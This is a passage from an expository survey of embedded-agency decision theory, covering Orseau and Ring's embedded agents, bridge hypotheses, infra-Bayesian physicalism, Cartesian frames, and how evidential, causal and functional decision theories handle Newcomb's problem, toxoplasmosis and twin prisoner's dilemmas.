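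Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already gone further by moving the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, where other things can read and change them. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run, which may be different. The agent needs no separate percepts, because anything it perceives is a change to its memory. But a computer of unlimited power outside the environment still runs the agent's program.

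In the second stage, the environment runs the program as well, with whatever time and memory it has available. The agent is now a string of bits that the environment computes and may rewrite. If π₁ is the initial string and πₜ is the string at step *t*, the value of a sequence of strings is

> V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier strings into πₜ, *u* is the utility of what has happened so far, and γₜ is the importance of step *t*. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value among those no longer than the programmers are prepared to write. The string can grow or shrink after that.

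AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, but this definition takes only one, over the initial string. It then sums over what might happen to the agent in the world. If an anvil crushes the computer, the string changes into something that no longer chooses, and the sum includes that outcome like any other. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial string makes a genuine choice, and they note that the programmers are part of the world too.

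They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 at every step for which the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. That square may need sophisticated ways to detect and avoid gliders, but it need not contain a representation of the utility function. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may soon disappear.

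Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded in an environment, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their objection has force because AIXI's definition specifies how an agent forms beliefs and uses them to choose, while Orseau and Ring's definition ranks initial strings by how well they would do and does not specify how a good one would work. The probabilities in ρ belong to whoever does the ranking, and the agent may have no beliefs at all. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, and that their framework makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions.

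Orseau and Ring's treatment of self-reference has the same limitation. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions is making predictions about a world that includes the calculation. They avoid this problem by evaluating each candidate agent from outside and picking the best, which will deal with self-reference only as far as doing so improves its results. An agent that has to do its own reasoning still faces the problem. In work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. They then studied an agent that can modify itself and sees its future versions as ordinary parts of its environment. In their formal-logic model, a naive approach can lead to faulty reasoning that lets the agent put off an important task forever.

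The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what the view from outside leaves out. Suppose the world copies the initial string into a second room before the game begins. A string that cooperates then gets 2 and one that defects gets 1, so the definition ranks the cooperator higher. This ranking involves no dispute about evidence, because whoever picks the string causes both moves. But the definition does not specify what either copy should expect of the other once the game has started. Before a copy could use such a model itself, it would have to work out which of the world's bits are its own.

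## Finding oneself in a physical description of the world

Suppose a Game of Life grid contains two computers. In the left one, a glider arriving at a certain spot stands for 1 and a gap in the stream of gliders stands for 0. In the right one, a small stable block of cells stands for 0 and an empty space stands for 1. The computers have different layouts and speeds, but they run the same program on the same input. The input describes the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the program outputs 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect.

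A complete description of this world lists which cells are on at each step, with nothing marked "I cooperate". To treat cooperating as evidence, the program needs a specification of which possible grid histories count as cooperating. These might be the histories with a glider at the left computer's output, those with no block at the right computer's output, or those that meet both conditions.

This question does not arise in the models of Everitt and colleagues and of Meulemans and colleagues. Unlike a model made only of cells or particles, their models have a designated place for the agent's action in every history.

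### Bridge hypotheses

Percepts raise the same difficulty. An agent sees red, but its physical model of the world contains only particles. Bensinger calls a belief that connects the two a *bridge hypothesis*, and lists finding a reasonable prior for such beliefs as a subproblem of naturalized induction.

He illustrates the idea with Cai, an imaginary agent that sees a series of colours, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is black, white or grey, and that the colours show the states of its four neighbours in turn. On one hypothesis, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but the laws for how the tiles change are complicated. On another, the laws are simpler but the link between tiles and colours is more complicated. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they predict different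 things about what it will see next.

An agent can therefore simplify its physics by complicating its bridge, so its prior has to penalize complexity in both. If the prior doesn't penalize complicated bridges, the agent could believe that the whole universe is a small object such as an apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some experience. If the prior allows only the simplest bridges, the agent will conclude that the world consists of things structured like its own experiences. A designer could fix the bridge in advance, but would need to be certain how the machine's hardware produces its percepts, and replacing a part might make the bridge false.

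Bridges can also map decisions to physical events. In the grid, the program's decision could be the event at the left output, the event at the right output, or both. Since the two computers receive the same input, all three hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the program cannot learn from its observations which is correct.

AIXI's programs also have to contain bridges, because they must print what the agent's camera will show. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel expect the rule that locates the camera and translates particles into pixels to take more bits than the laws of physics. They argue that this added length can hurt practical learners much more than a Solomonoff-style learner, for which a thousand extra bits lead to only about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions. The time practical learners need may grow faster than the length of the hypothesis.

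Suppose someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of percepts, so AIXI can add "and then the laws of physics change" to a hypothesis without making it much longer. A physicist would give that idea almost no weight, because the laws of physics don't treat cameras specially and it takes a long description to pick one out in physical terms.

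### Oesterheld's argument

In 2017 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argued that the missing bridge is a problem for choosing as well as for learning. His argument has three premises:

1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rate an action by averaging utility over possible worlds, so both need the probability of each world given the action and the agent's observations. EDT gets it by ordinary conditioning and CDT by a causal rule.
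2. If the agent is part of the world, this probability depends on which physical events count as the agent making those observations and taking that action.
3. Neither theory specifies which events count.

Therefore, neither theory recommends anything to such an agent until someone fills the gap, and different ways of filling it may lead to different recommendations.

Oesterheld's example for the second premise has five equally likely worlds. Two contain no agents, and a third contains an agent that observes something else. The agent's observation rules out these three and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Suppose the agent presses a button in one of these two worlds but not in the other. Given that the agent presses, it is certain to be in the first, so EDT chooses whichever action the agent takes in the better world. This reasoning requires correctly identifying which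 worlds contain the agent with its observation. That is easy for a world containing only rocks, but harder if the world contains a computer that runs a slightly different version of the agent's code.

One could try to repair the third premise by counting a physical process as an instance of a program to the extent that its results match the program's output, which Oesterheld thinks goes in the right direction but does not solve the problem. Merge sort and insertion sort turn any list into the same sorted list by quite different steps, so matching outputs do not show that two processes have the same experiences. There is also no single number that measures how two processes depend on each other and could serve as the probability that one implements the other. Oesterheld suspects there is no fact about whether a given piece of matter implements a given algorithm, because no test could settle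 it.

The sorting example matters more for deciding which machine one might be than for predicting another machine's choice. A player in the prisoner's dilemma wants to know what the other room will output, regardless of how the room computes it. But if the player is using its observations to rule out worlds, it has to know which machines could have made those observations.

Oesterheld proposes adding to every possible world an imaginary agent, a *logical zombie*, that has no causal contact with anything else. The real agent pretends to be certain that it is the zombie and then applies EDT, so it doesn't have to sort the worlds. In the grid, it considers what the cells would probably do if the zombie cooperated, and finds that both computers would cooperate. Worlds of rocks may keep a high probability, but they are the same whatever the zombie does, so they don't affect the choice. This approach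 doesn't help CDT, which would be indifferent between all the zombie's actions because they cause nothing.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), replied that UDT already did this. A UDT agent chooses a policy for all possible inputs and does not revise its probabilities for worlds as evidence comes in. In the version Dai favoured, the agent conditions on its source code implementing a certain policy. This supposition refers to a program and not to any particular computer, so the agent doesn't have to find itself first. Dai could not see what problem the zombies solved that UDT did not. Oesterheld answered that his proposal was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this kind, but that he wanted such a theory in order to do without bridges, whereas others had given up ordinary EDT because of counterexamples he did not accept.

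One reader of Bensinger's work sketched how a UDT agent might find itself in a physical description of the world. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if my program turns these inputs into those outputs, the world develops like this". To prove one about the grid, it would have to follow the program's steps through the gliders on the left and the blocks on the right, and so would discover both computers. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* describes UDT as eliminating bridge hypotheses by eliminating updatable hypotheses altogether, and leaves open whether this solves the problem.

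This solves part of the problem. If a computer runs exactly the agent's program, a sufficiently capable agent can deduce the connection between them by logic. If the program is merely similar, there may be no connection to prove. The agent then needs joint probabilities for the outputs of different programs, which neither Dai's reply nor Oesterheld's proposal provides.

### Which programs does a world run?

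Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, gives a definite test for whether a program is running somewhere. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical world and what programs output. The theory uses connections between the two. For example, someone who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the answer or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that they will be the same.

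Under this test, a world runs a program if it would look physically different depending on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, so they overlap by 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is the probability that the world runs the program. This probability would be 0 if the lamp were equally likely to be lit for either output, and 1 if it were always lit for output 1 and never for output 0.

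*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of calculating 7 × 9. A world has not run this calculation at all only if nothing in it depends on the answer. In such a world, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

An agent finds itself by applying the test to its own source code. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its program would respond to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it would raise the right. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, the world runs the agent's program with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one. The agent can work this out without a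 separate rule for translating particles into redness.

In the grid, an output of 1 means a glider on the left and no block on the right, and an output of 0 means the reverse. Because the world looks different in the two cases, it runs the program, even though the encodings differ. When the agent supposes that its program cooperates, both computers cooperate. Ogren therefore describes these agents as using functional decision theory, which treats a decision as determining what one's program outputs wherever it runs.

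Kosoy's theory does not count how many copies of a program a world contains. A world either runs the program on a given input or does not, perhaps with some probability in between. To show why copies are hard to count, Kosoy asked Filan to consider two servers in different rooms, then the same servers side by side, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Two copies seem to have become one, but it is hard to say at which step. Kosoy and Appel also do not hold the agent responsible for copies that someone has started up with false memories, because the agent could not then trust its own memory enough to learn anything.

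The test requires the agent's hypotheses to leave its own output unspecified. If a hypothesis specified the output, there would be no alternative to compare it with, and the program would count as running in every world. The theory therefore lets an agent hold a set of probability distributions without ranking them and choose the policy that does best in the worst case.

Whether a world runs a program then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Suppose the computer on the right runs a different program from the agent's. If the agent is certain that the two programs always give the same output, that computer's cells vary with the agent's output, and the test finds the agent's program there too. If the agent doesn't know this, the test might not find it. Kosoy and Appel raise a general version of this objection. They suggest that once an agent has learned a fact about a program, that knowledge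 is part of the physical world, where other agents can also take it into account. They do not claim to have settled whether the test is objective.

Awkwardly, the original theory could also never rule out that a program was running, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal some small detail that depended on the program. Kosoy and Appel found that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, this makes death the worst possible outcome and an extra copy never a bad thing, since only the best-off copy counts. They admitted that human preferences do not seem to work like this.

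Under Ogren's revision, a hypothesis can specify that a program is not running. But an agent that has no idea how programs and physics are connected becomes certain that they are not connected at all, when it ought to keep every possibility open. This is a problem for an agent trying to find itself in a physical description of the world. Nobody has yet proved that such agents learn well, which Ogren calls the biggest hole in the theory.

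Kosoy does not think an agent needs physicalism to deal with copies and predictors. She told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents with an ordinary boundary between themselves and the environment can already handle Newcomb's problem, and that physicalism is more like having a better prior. A player that already knows the other room runs its program does not have to search for itself unless it wants to know how common such rooms are, but a player that has only the grid must search.

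### Many ways to divide one world

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do not look for the correct boundary between agent and environment. They allow many boundaries and study how these are related. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair:

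> A × E → W

A Cartesian frame is a decision table whose entries are worlds. In Newcomb's problem, the rows are taking one box and taking both, and the columns are the opaque box being full and being empty. Each frame on its own is dualistic, but the same set of worlds *W* can have many frames.

For the two computers, *W* could contain four worlds, one for each combination of moves. If the left computer is the agent, the frame is

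| | Right cooperates | Right defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Left cooperates** | Both cooperate | Only left cooperates |
| **Left defects** | Only right cooperates | Both defect |

If the program is the agent, the environment has nothing left to choose:

| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | Both cooperate |
| **Program defects** | Both defect |

Both frames come from a larger one in which a team chooses the two computers' moves separately and so has four options. Assigning the right computer's move to the environment, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *externalizing*, produces the first table. Committing the team to the two options in which both computers make the same move produces the second.

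The choice of frame determines what the agent can control. In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent controls a property if some row has it in every column and another row has it in none. The left computer can prevent mutual cooperation by defecting but cannot ensure it. The program can do both, so it controls whether the two rooms cooperate. The two tables represent the two sides of the disagreement about how much one's decision determines, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

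Dividing a team can also lose information. In an example from Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the possible worlds differ only in whether anyone pressed it. Together they fully determine the outcome. But their two separate frames are not enough to reconstruct the team's frame, because each is compatible with a third person who might also press the button. Similarly, the left computer's table includes two worlds in which the computers act differently, but does not show that these never happen.

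Probabilities could supply the missing correlation, but the framework does not have any yet. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding a probability measure over environments. If that measure were the same for every row, the left computer, like the dualistic player at the start, would give its copy the same chance of cooperating whatever it did itself. The correlation has to come from either the choice of the program's frame or probabilities that link rows to columns.

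Frames can express any answer to Oesterheld's question about which events are the agent's action, but they don't select one. Shah points out that they take free choice as basic, so they don't apply directly to deterministic physics, where a grid with a fixed starting position has only one history. They also don't identify agents. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example of a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight.

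### Is a near-copy me?

Suppose two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If agent 1 presses, the world gains 1 unit of value, and if agent 2 presses, it loses 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. Oesterheld uses this case to show how much your decision depends on whether agent 2 is also an instance of you.

On a wide criterion it is, so pressing means that both agents press, for a total of −49, compared with 0 if neither does. EDT therefore recommends not pressing. CDT does too, because the agent cannot tell which of the two it is, and if both are equally likely, the causal effect of pressing is worth −24.5 on average.

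On a narrow criterion, agent 2 is a separate thing whose behaviour you have to infer. CDT now recommends pressing, because pressing adds 1 whatever agent 2 does. Let *p* be the probability that agent 2 presses if you do, and *q* the probability that it presses if you don't. Under EDT, pressing is worth 1 − 50*p* and not pressing is worth −50*q*, so EDT recommends not pressing whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 2 percentage points. If *p* is 90 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, the values are −44 and −5, and EDT recommends not pressing, as it does on the wide criterion.

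If *p* is 51 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the values are −24.5 and −25, and EDT presses. The wide criterion leads to a worse choice here, because using it means assuming that two nearly independent agents will act alike. In cases like this, EDT seems to do better with a narrow criterion and well-judged probabilities. When the other agent is an exact copy, EDT makes the same choice under either criterion. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates under both, while CDT cooperates only if "my action" means the moves in both rooms.

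The agreement no longer holds when the near-copy is in a different possible world. In Oesterheld's second case, only one of two worlds exists, and each would contain one agent with one button. Pressing gains 1 in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is also an instance of you, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of −24.5, and both theories imply that you should not press. If it is not, world 2 contains nobody with your observations, so you conclude that world 2 does not exist, and both theories imply that you should press.

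Careful inference about the near-copy cannot close this gap, because the narrow criterion leaves no near-copy to make inferences about. An agent that pretends to be a logical zombie refrains, since it never takes its own existence as evidence against world 2. It would refrain even if world 2 plainly contained no implementation of its program. Oesterheld concedes that this is often counterintuitive, but an agent that wants to rule out world 2 needs a bridge to tell which agents could be itself.

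## Whether to act on such evidence

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs 1 per cent of the time, a causal decision theorist is 99 per cent sure, as she takes both boxes, that the opaque one does not contain the million. An evidential decision theorist would agree with her about that, but they disagree about whether this belief should have counted when she was comparing her options.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can therefore share one naturalistic model. In the one-step model of Everitt and colleagues, a hidden state *s* influences both the action *a* and the percept *e*. Both theories choose the action with the highest expected utility, but they calculate the probability of each percept differently:

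> EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)
>
> CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The *do-operator* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and represents an action imposed on the model from outside. To calculate the effect of do(*a*), one deletes the factor *P*(*a* | *s*) from the model and sets the action to *a* in *P*(*e* | *s*, *a*). The action is then independent of the hidden state, whose probability stays at *P*(*s*). In the office with the cat pictures, EDT uses the 56 per cent chance of bad air and CDT uses the 30 per cent chance. Either theory supplies the distribution that Savage's rule lacked, but both assume, as Oesterheld objected, that the agent knows which events are its own actions.

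In Newcomb's problem, *s* is the contents of the opaque box. With even prior odds and a 1 per cent error rate, the expected winnings in dollars are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 |
| **CDT** | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

Changing the prior odds changes the expected values CDT assigns to the two choices, but they stay exactly $1,000 apart. EDT prefers taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

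### What the agent cannot change

The argument for CDT is that an action should not change one's view of things it cannot affect. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the agent takes both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks why the agent should not follow advice she already knows the friend would give.

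An evidentialist can correctly answer that taking an action gives evidence about the hidden state if the action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, regardless of the causal structure. This is consistent with CDT. Evidentialists and causal decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence is a reason to act, and in some cases almost everyone thinks it is not.

Everitt and colleagues use an imaginary parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. Half of all agents have the parasite. Of these, 80 per cent pet the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy agents. The expected utilities are:

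| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| **CDT** | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

In the *toxoplasmosis problem*, an agent who follows EDT gives up a harmless pleasure because it is a sign of an infection, even though giving it up doesn't affect whether the agent is infected. This is a newer version of the *smoking lesion*, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does no harm. Neal knows of nobody who thinks that a person who believed this story should give up smoking.

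To apply this judgement to Newcomb's problem, Neal describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people choose. You learn that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of people take one box, and you consider the two equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, you should think there is an 80 per cent chance that your choice will match the majority's. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But people who take one box get rich only if most people do the same, and because everyone's opaque box has the same contents, people who take both always leave with $1,000 more.

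Neal argues that realistic predictors are not very different. A predictor could probably be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time using ordinary facts about people, such as their schooling and what they have read. A person's choice and the forecast would then be correlated through many common causes, most of them unknown. For any given set of these causes, taking both boxes pays better, so Neal concludes that taking both is also right when one doesn't know which causes are present. An evidentialist need not accept this last step, because in the ordinary Newcomb problem, unlike the impersonal one, the people who take one box do end up richer.

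### Agents that end up rich

With a 1 per cent error rate, people who take one box win $990,000 on average and people who take both win $11,000. Evidentialists use these figures in an argument philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?". Causal theorists reply that each person who took one box could have had $1,000 more by taking both. They are comparing what one person could have won from the same boxes, whereas the evidentialists' averages come from different people, who mostly found different amounts in the opaque box.

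Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a version of the evidentialist's comparison precise. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to adopt one decision theory, for example through education. If people have correct beliefs, and their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do, CDT never does worse than EDT on average. Newcomb's problem may violate the second condition, because the predictor may respond to how people decide. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. With the usual sums, EDT does better if

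> Δ > 1,000 / 1,000,000

so a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the predictor runs a perfect simulation of each person, Δ is 1 and EDT does far better. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. She may wish that someone had taught her EDT before the prediction, but that gives her no reason to leave $1,000 behind now.

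Neal thinks that simulation changes what CDT recommends. If the simulation is a conscious being with the same thoughts as the original, the person choosing cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and cares only about what the real person wins, taking one box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, and CDT recommends it because of its effects. The same reasoning does not lead to cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because whichever room the player is in, its move has no effect on the other room.

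CDT also has an awkward case, which comes from Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing, because before choosing Paul believes he is probably not a psychopath. EDT recommends not pressing, as do most people, because if he pressed he would have reason to believe he is one. Pressing is evidence that the button will kill him, and it seems reckless to ignore that evidence.

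*Egan and Agents* tries to get both cases right by keeping EDT but first testing it, holding fixed each possible answer to a question that the agent's choice cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's choice is the worse one whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows in advance that its evidence will mislead it. It should then calculate as if both actions gave the box the same chance of being full, which leads it to take both boxes. For Paul, leaving the button alone is the right choice if he is a psychopath, so the evidence will not necessarily mislead him. Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, disputes this combination of verdicts. He argues that Egan's case cannot count against CDT if taking both boxes is right, provided that rational preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

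### Knowing one's own inclinations

EDT can be defended in the kitten case with the *tickle defence*. Suppose that the parasite makes people pet kittens by giving them an urge (the "tickle"), which 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of healthy people have, and that almost everyone acts on it. An agent that notices the urge is already 80 per cent sure that it has the parasite, and petting the kitten will not make it any surer. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8. For an agent that notices no urge, petting is worth −1 and not petting −2. EDT therefore recommends petting the kitten in both cases.

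*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) traces how Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the defence to cases with no noticeable urge. Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about that cause. This knowledge is called a *metatickle*. It makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem as well, so an evidentialist who relies on it in every case can no longer claim that evidentialists end up richer.

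Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that any theory is hard to follow for someone who lacks the information it needs, and that CDT is also demanding to use.

Neal objects that the common cause might affect which decision rule a person uses. In his version of the smoking lesion, everyone knows the facts and wants to smoke, so the urge to smoke isn't evidence of the lesion. But people with the lesion tend to find CDT convincing, and people without it tend to find EDT convincing. Eells had ruled out such an effect because he assumed that all rational people use the same, correct rule. Neal answers that people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so many careful thinkers must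 have been wrong about decision theory for decades.

Deliberation may also fail to reach the self-knowledge that Eells described. EDT prefers one box whenever the probability of a full box is more than 1/1000 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, where 1/1000 is the ratio of the two prizes. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who leans towards whichever action currently looks better, and whose choice carries less evidence as she becomes surer what she will do. While she is undecided, the evidence is strong, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes more certain, the difference in probability falls to 1/1000. Both actions then look equally good, and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box.

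Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, since her choice would still be evidence about the box. In his model she keeps learning about her inclinations even when the two actions look equally good. The difference then falls below 1/1000, taking both boxes starts to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both. He concludes that EDT and CDT agree for an agent that acts with *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. They can still disagree if the agent believes the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent cannot find out by reflection.

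An exact copy is a problem for this reconciliation, even if the agent has integrity. Jeffrey thought that a prisoner who has almost made up his mind knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will know after acting. A player that is about to defect may be almost certain that its copy will defect. But the copy shares the player's inclinations, its knowledge of them and any last-minute change of mind. If the player supposes that it will cooperate after all, it should suppose that the copy will too. Throughout the deliberation, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the player cooperates and 0 given that it defects, so EDT keeps recommending cooperation.

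### Acting over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly has to decide how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways of extending EDT to many steps, and one way of extending CDT. These differ in the probability they give to the hidden state after a history *h*:

> Action-evidential: P(s | h, next action)
>
> Policy-evidential: P(s | h, whole remaining policy)
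>
> Causal: P(s | h)

All three treat past actions as evidence, because these are part of the history. The action-evidential agent adds the action it is considering, and the policy-evidential agent adds everything it plans to do, including its responses to situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues proved that the same distinction makes no difference to CDT. Intervening on future actions removes their links to the hidden state, so they provide no evidence, however many of them the agent includes. The agents choose as follows:

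| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb** | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| **Newcomb with a contract** | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| **Newcomb with looking** | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| **Toxoplasmosis** | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| **Toxoplasmosis with a doctor** | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

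The contract costs $300,000 and binds the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The penalty will make it prefer taking one box, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will have $700,000 left after paying for the contract. The evidential agents take one box without a contract and expect $990,000, so they have no reason to sign.

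In the version where the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing, the evidential agents refuse to look. Once they had looked, their choice would give them no further evidence about the contents, so they would take both boxes. The policy-evidential agent values a plan to look and then take one box at $990,000, but it knows that it would not follow the plan.

Neither of the two evidential agents would pet the kitten, and they disagree only about whether to see the doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee worth 4. Among agents that stay away from the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten, while those with the parasite meet one only 20 per cent of the time.

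The action-evidential agent will count its restraint as evidence against infection only when it is with the kitten. Before that, it sees a 40 per cent chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean it has the parasite, and a 60 per cent chance of meeting one, after which its restraint would lower the probability of infection to 1/21. Staying away from the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. This is slightly worse than the fee, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent counts its whole plan as evidence from the beginning and puts the probability of infection at 11/31. Staying away is then worth about −3.5, so it stays away and saves the fee.

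Everitt and colleagues explain this by saying that the policy-evidential agent takes comfort from knowing that it would not pet a kitten, but the result also depends on an arbitrary detail of their example. An agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and the model gives it an even chance of choosing what the plan specifies. This halves the weight of the infected agents that meet no kitten. Without the second choice, all of them would fit the plan. The probability of infection given the plan would then be about 51 per cent, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. The two kinds of agent do differ, but a plan for meeting kittens is poor evidence of health when most infected agents never meet one.

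Everitt and colleagues think the best decision theory is the one whose users get the most utility. By that standard, they hold that the right choices are to take one box and pet the kitten. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends both, so they conclude that neither is the final answer.

### Paying for better news

Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", which means acting to get good signs without making anything better. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the accusation but think that Newcomb's problem is a bad example of it, since other theories take one box for different reasons. They also think it isn't a very good example that an EDT agent would pay $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box, because the payment at least prevents a later choice that the agent now thinks is a mistake.

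In their own example, captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds, with his memory of the first erased before the second. In each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

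If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent sure that the coin landed tails. If he pays, the second light is certain to be red and gives no evidence about the coin. The lights are then either red both times, which makes tails 90 per cent likely, or green and then red, which makes it 50 per cent likely. His probability of torture is therefore between 50 and 90 per cent. EDT recommends paying for this improvement, although the payment only makes the second light less informative and doesn't affect the coin.

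This is a strong case against EDT because no later decision depends on the payment and no one but John has to predict his choices. Isaacs and Levinstein add a version with twins who are sure to choose alike, for readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality. But the argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that he learns only that a red light appears at least once from seeing red now. On that view, paying brings no good news and EDT does not recommend it.

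Neal similarly objects that EDT would recommend paying for a test for the smoking lesion and then smoking whatever the result. This is plausible in his version, where the lesion inclines people towards CDT, because only users of EDT would pay, so paying would be a sign of health. If taking the test were no such sign, EDT would recommend against even a free one. With the figures for the kitten, testing and then petting is worth −4, while doing neither is worth −2.

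### Choosing what a program outputs

EDT treats the agent's choice as evidence about both a copy and a parasite, while CDT treats both as things the choice cannot affect. A third group of theories distinguishes the two because the agent's choice is logically linked to its copy's choice but not to the parasite. Everitt and colleagues cite the absence of this link from their causal graphs as one example of why neither EDT nor CDT is fully physicalistic.

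Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky set out *timeless decision theory* in 2010. Like an updateless agent, a timeless agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, but it updates on what it observes, which an updateless agent does not. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present a successor of the same name (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

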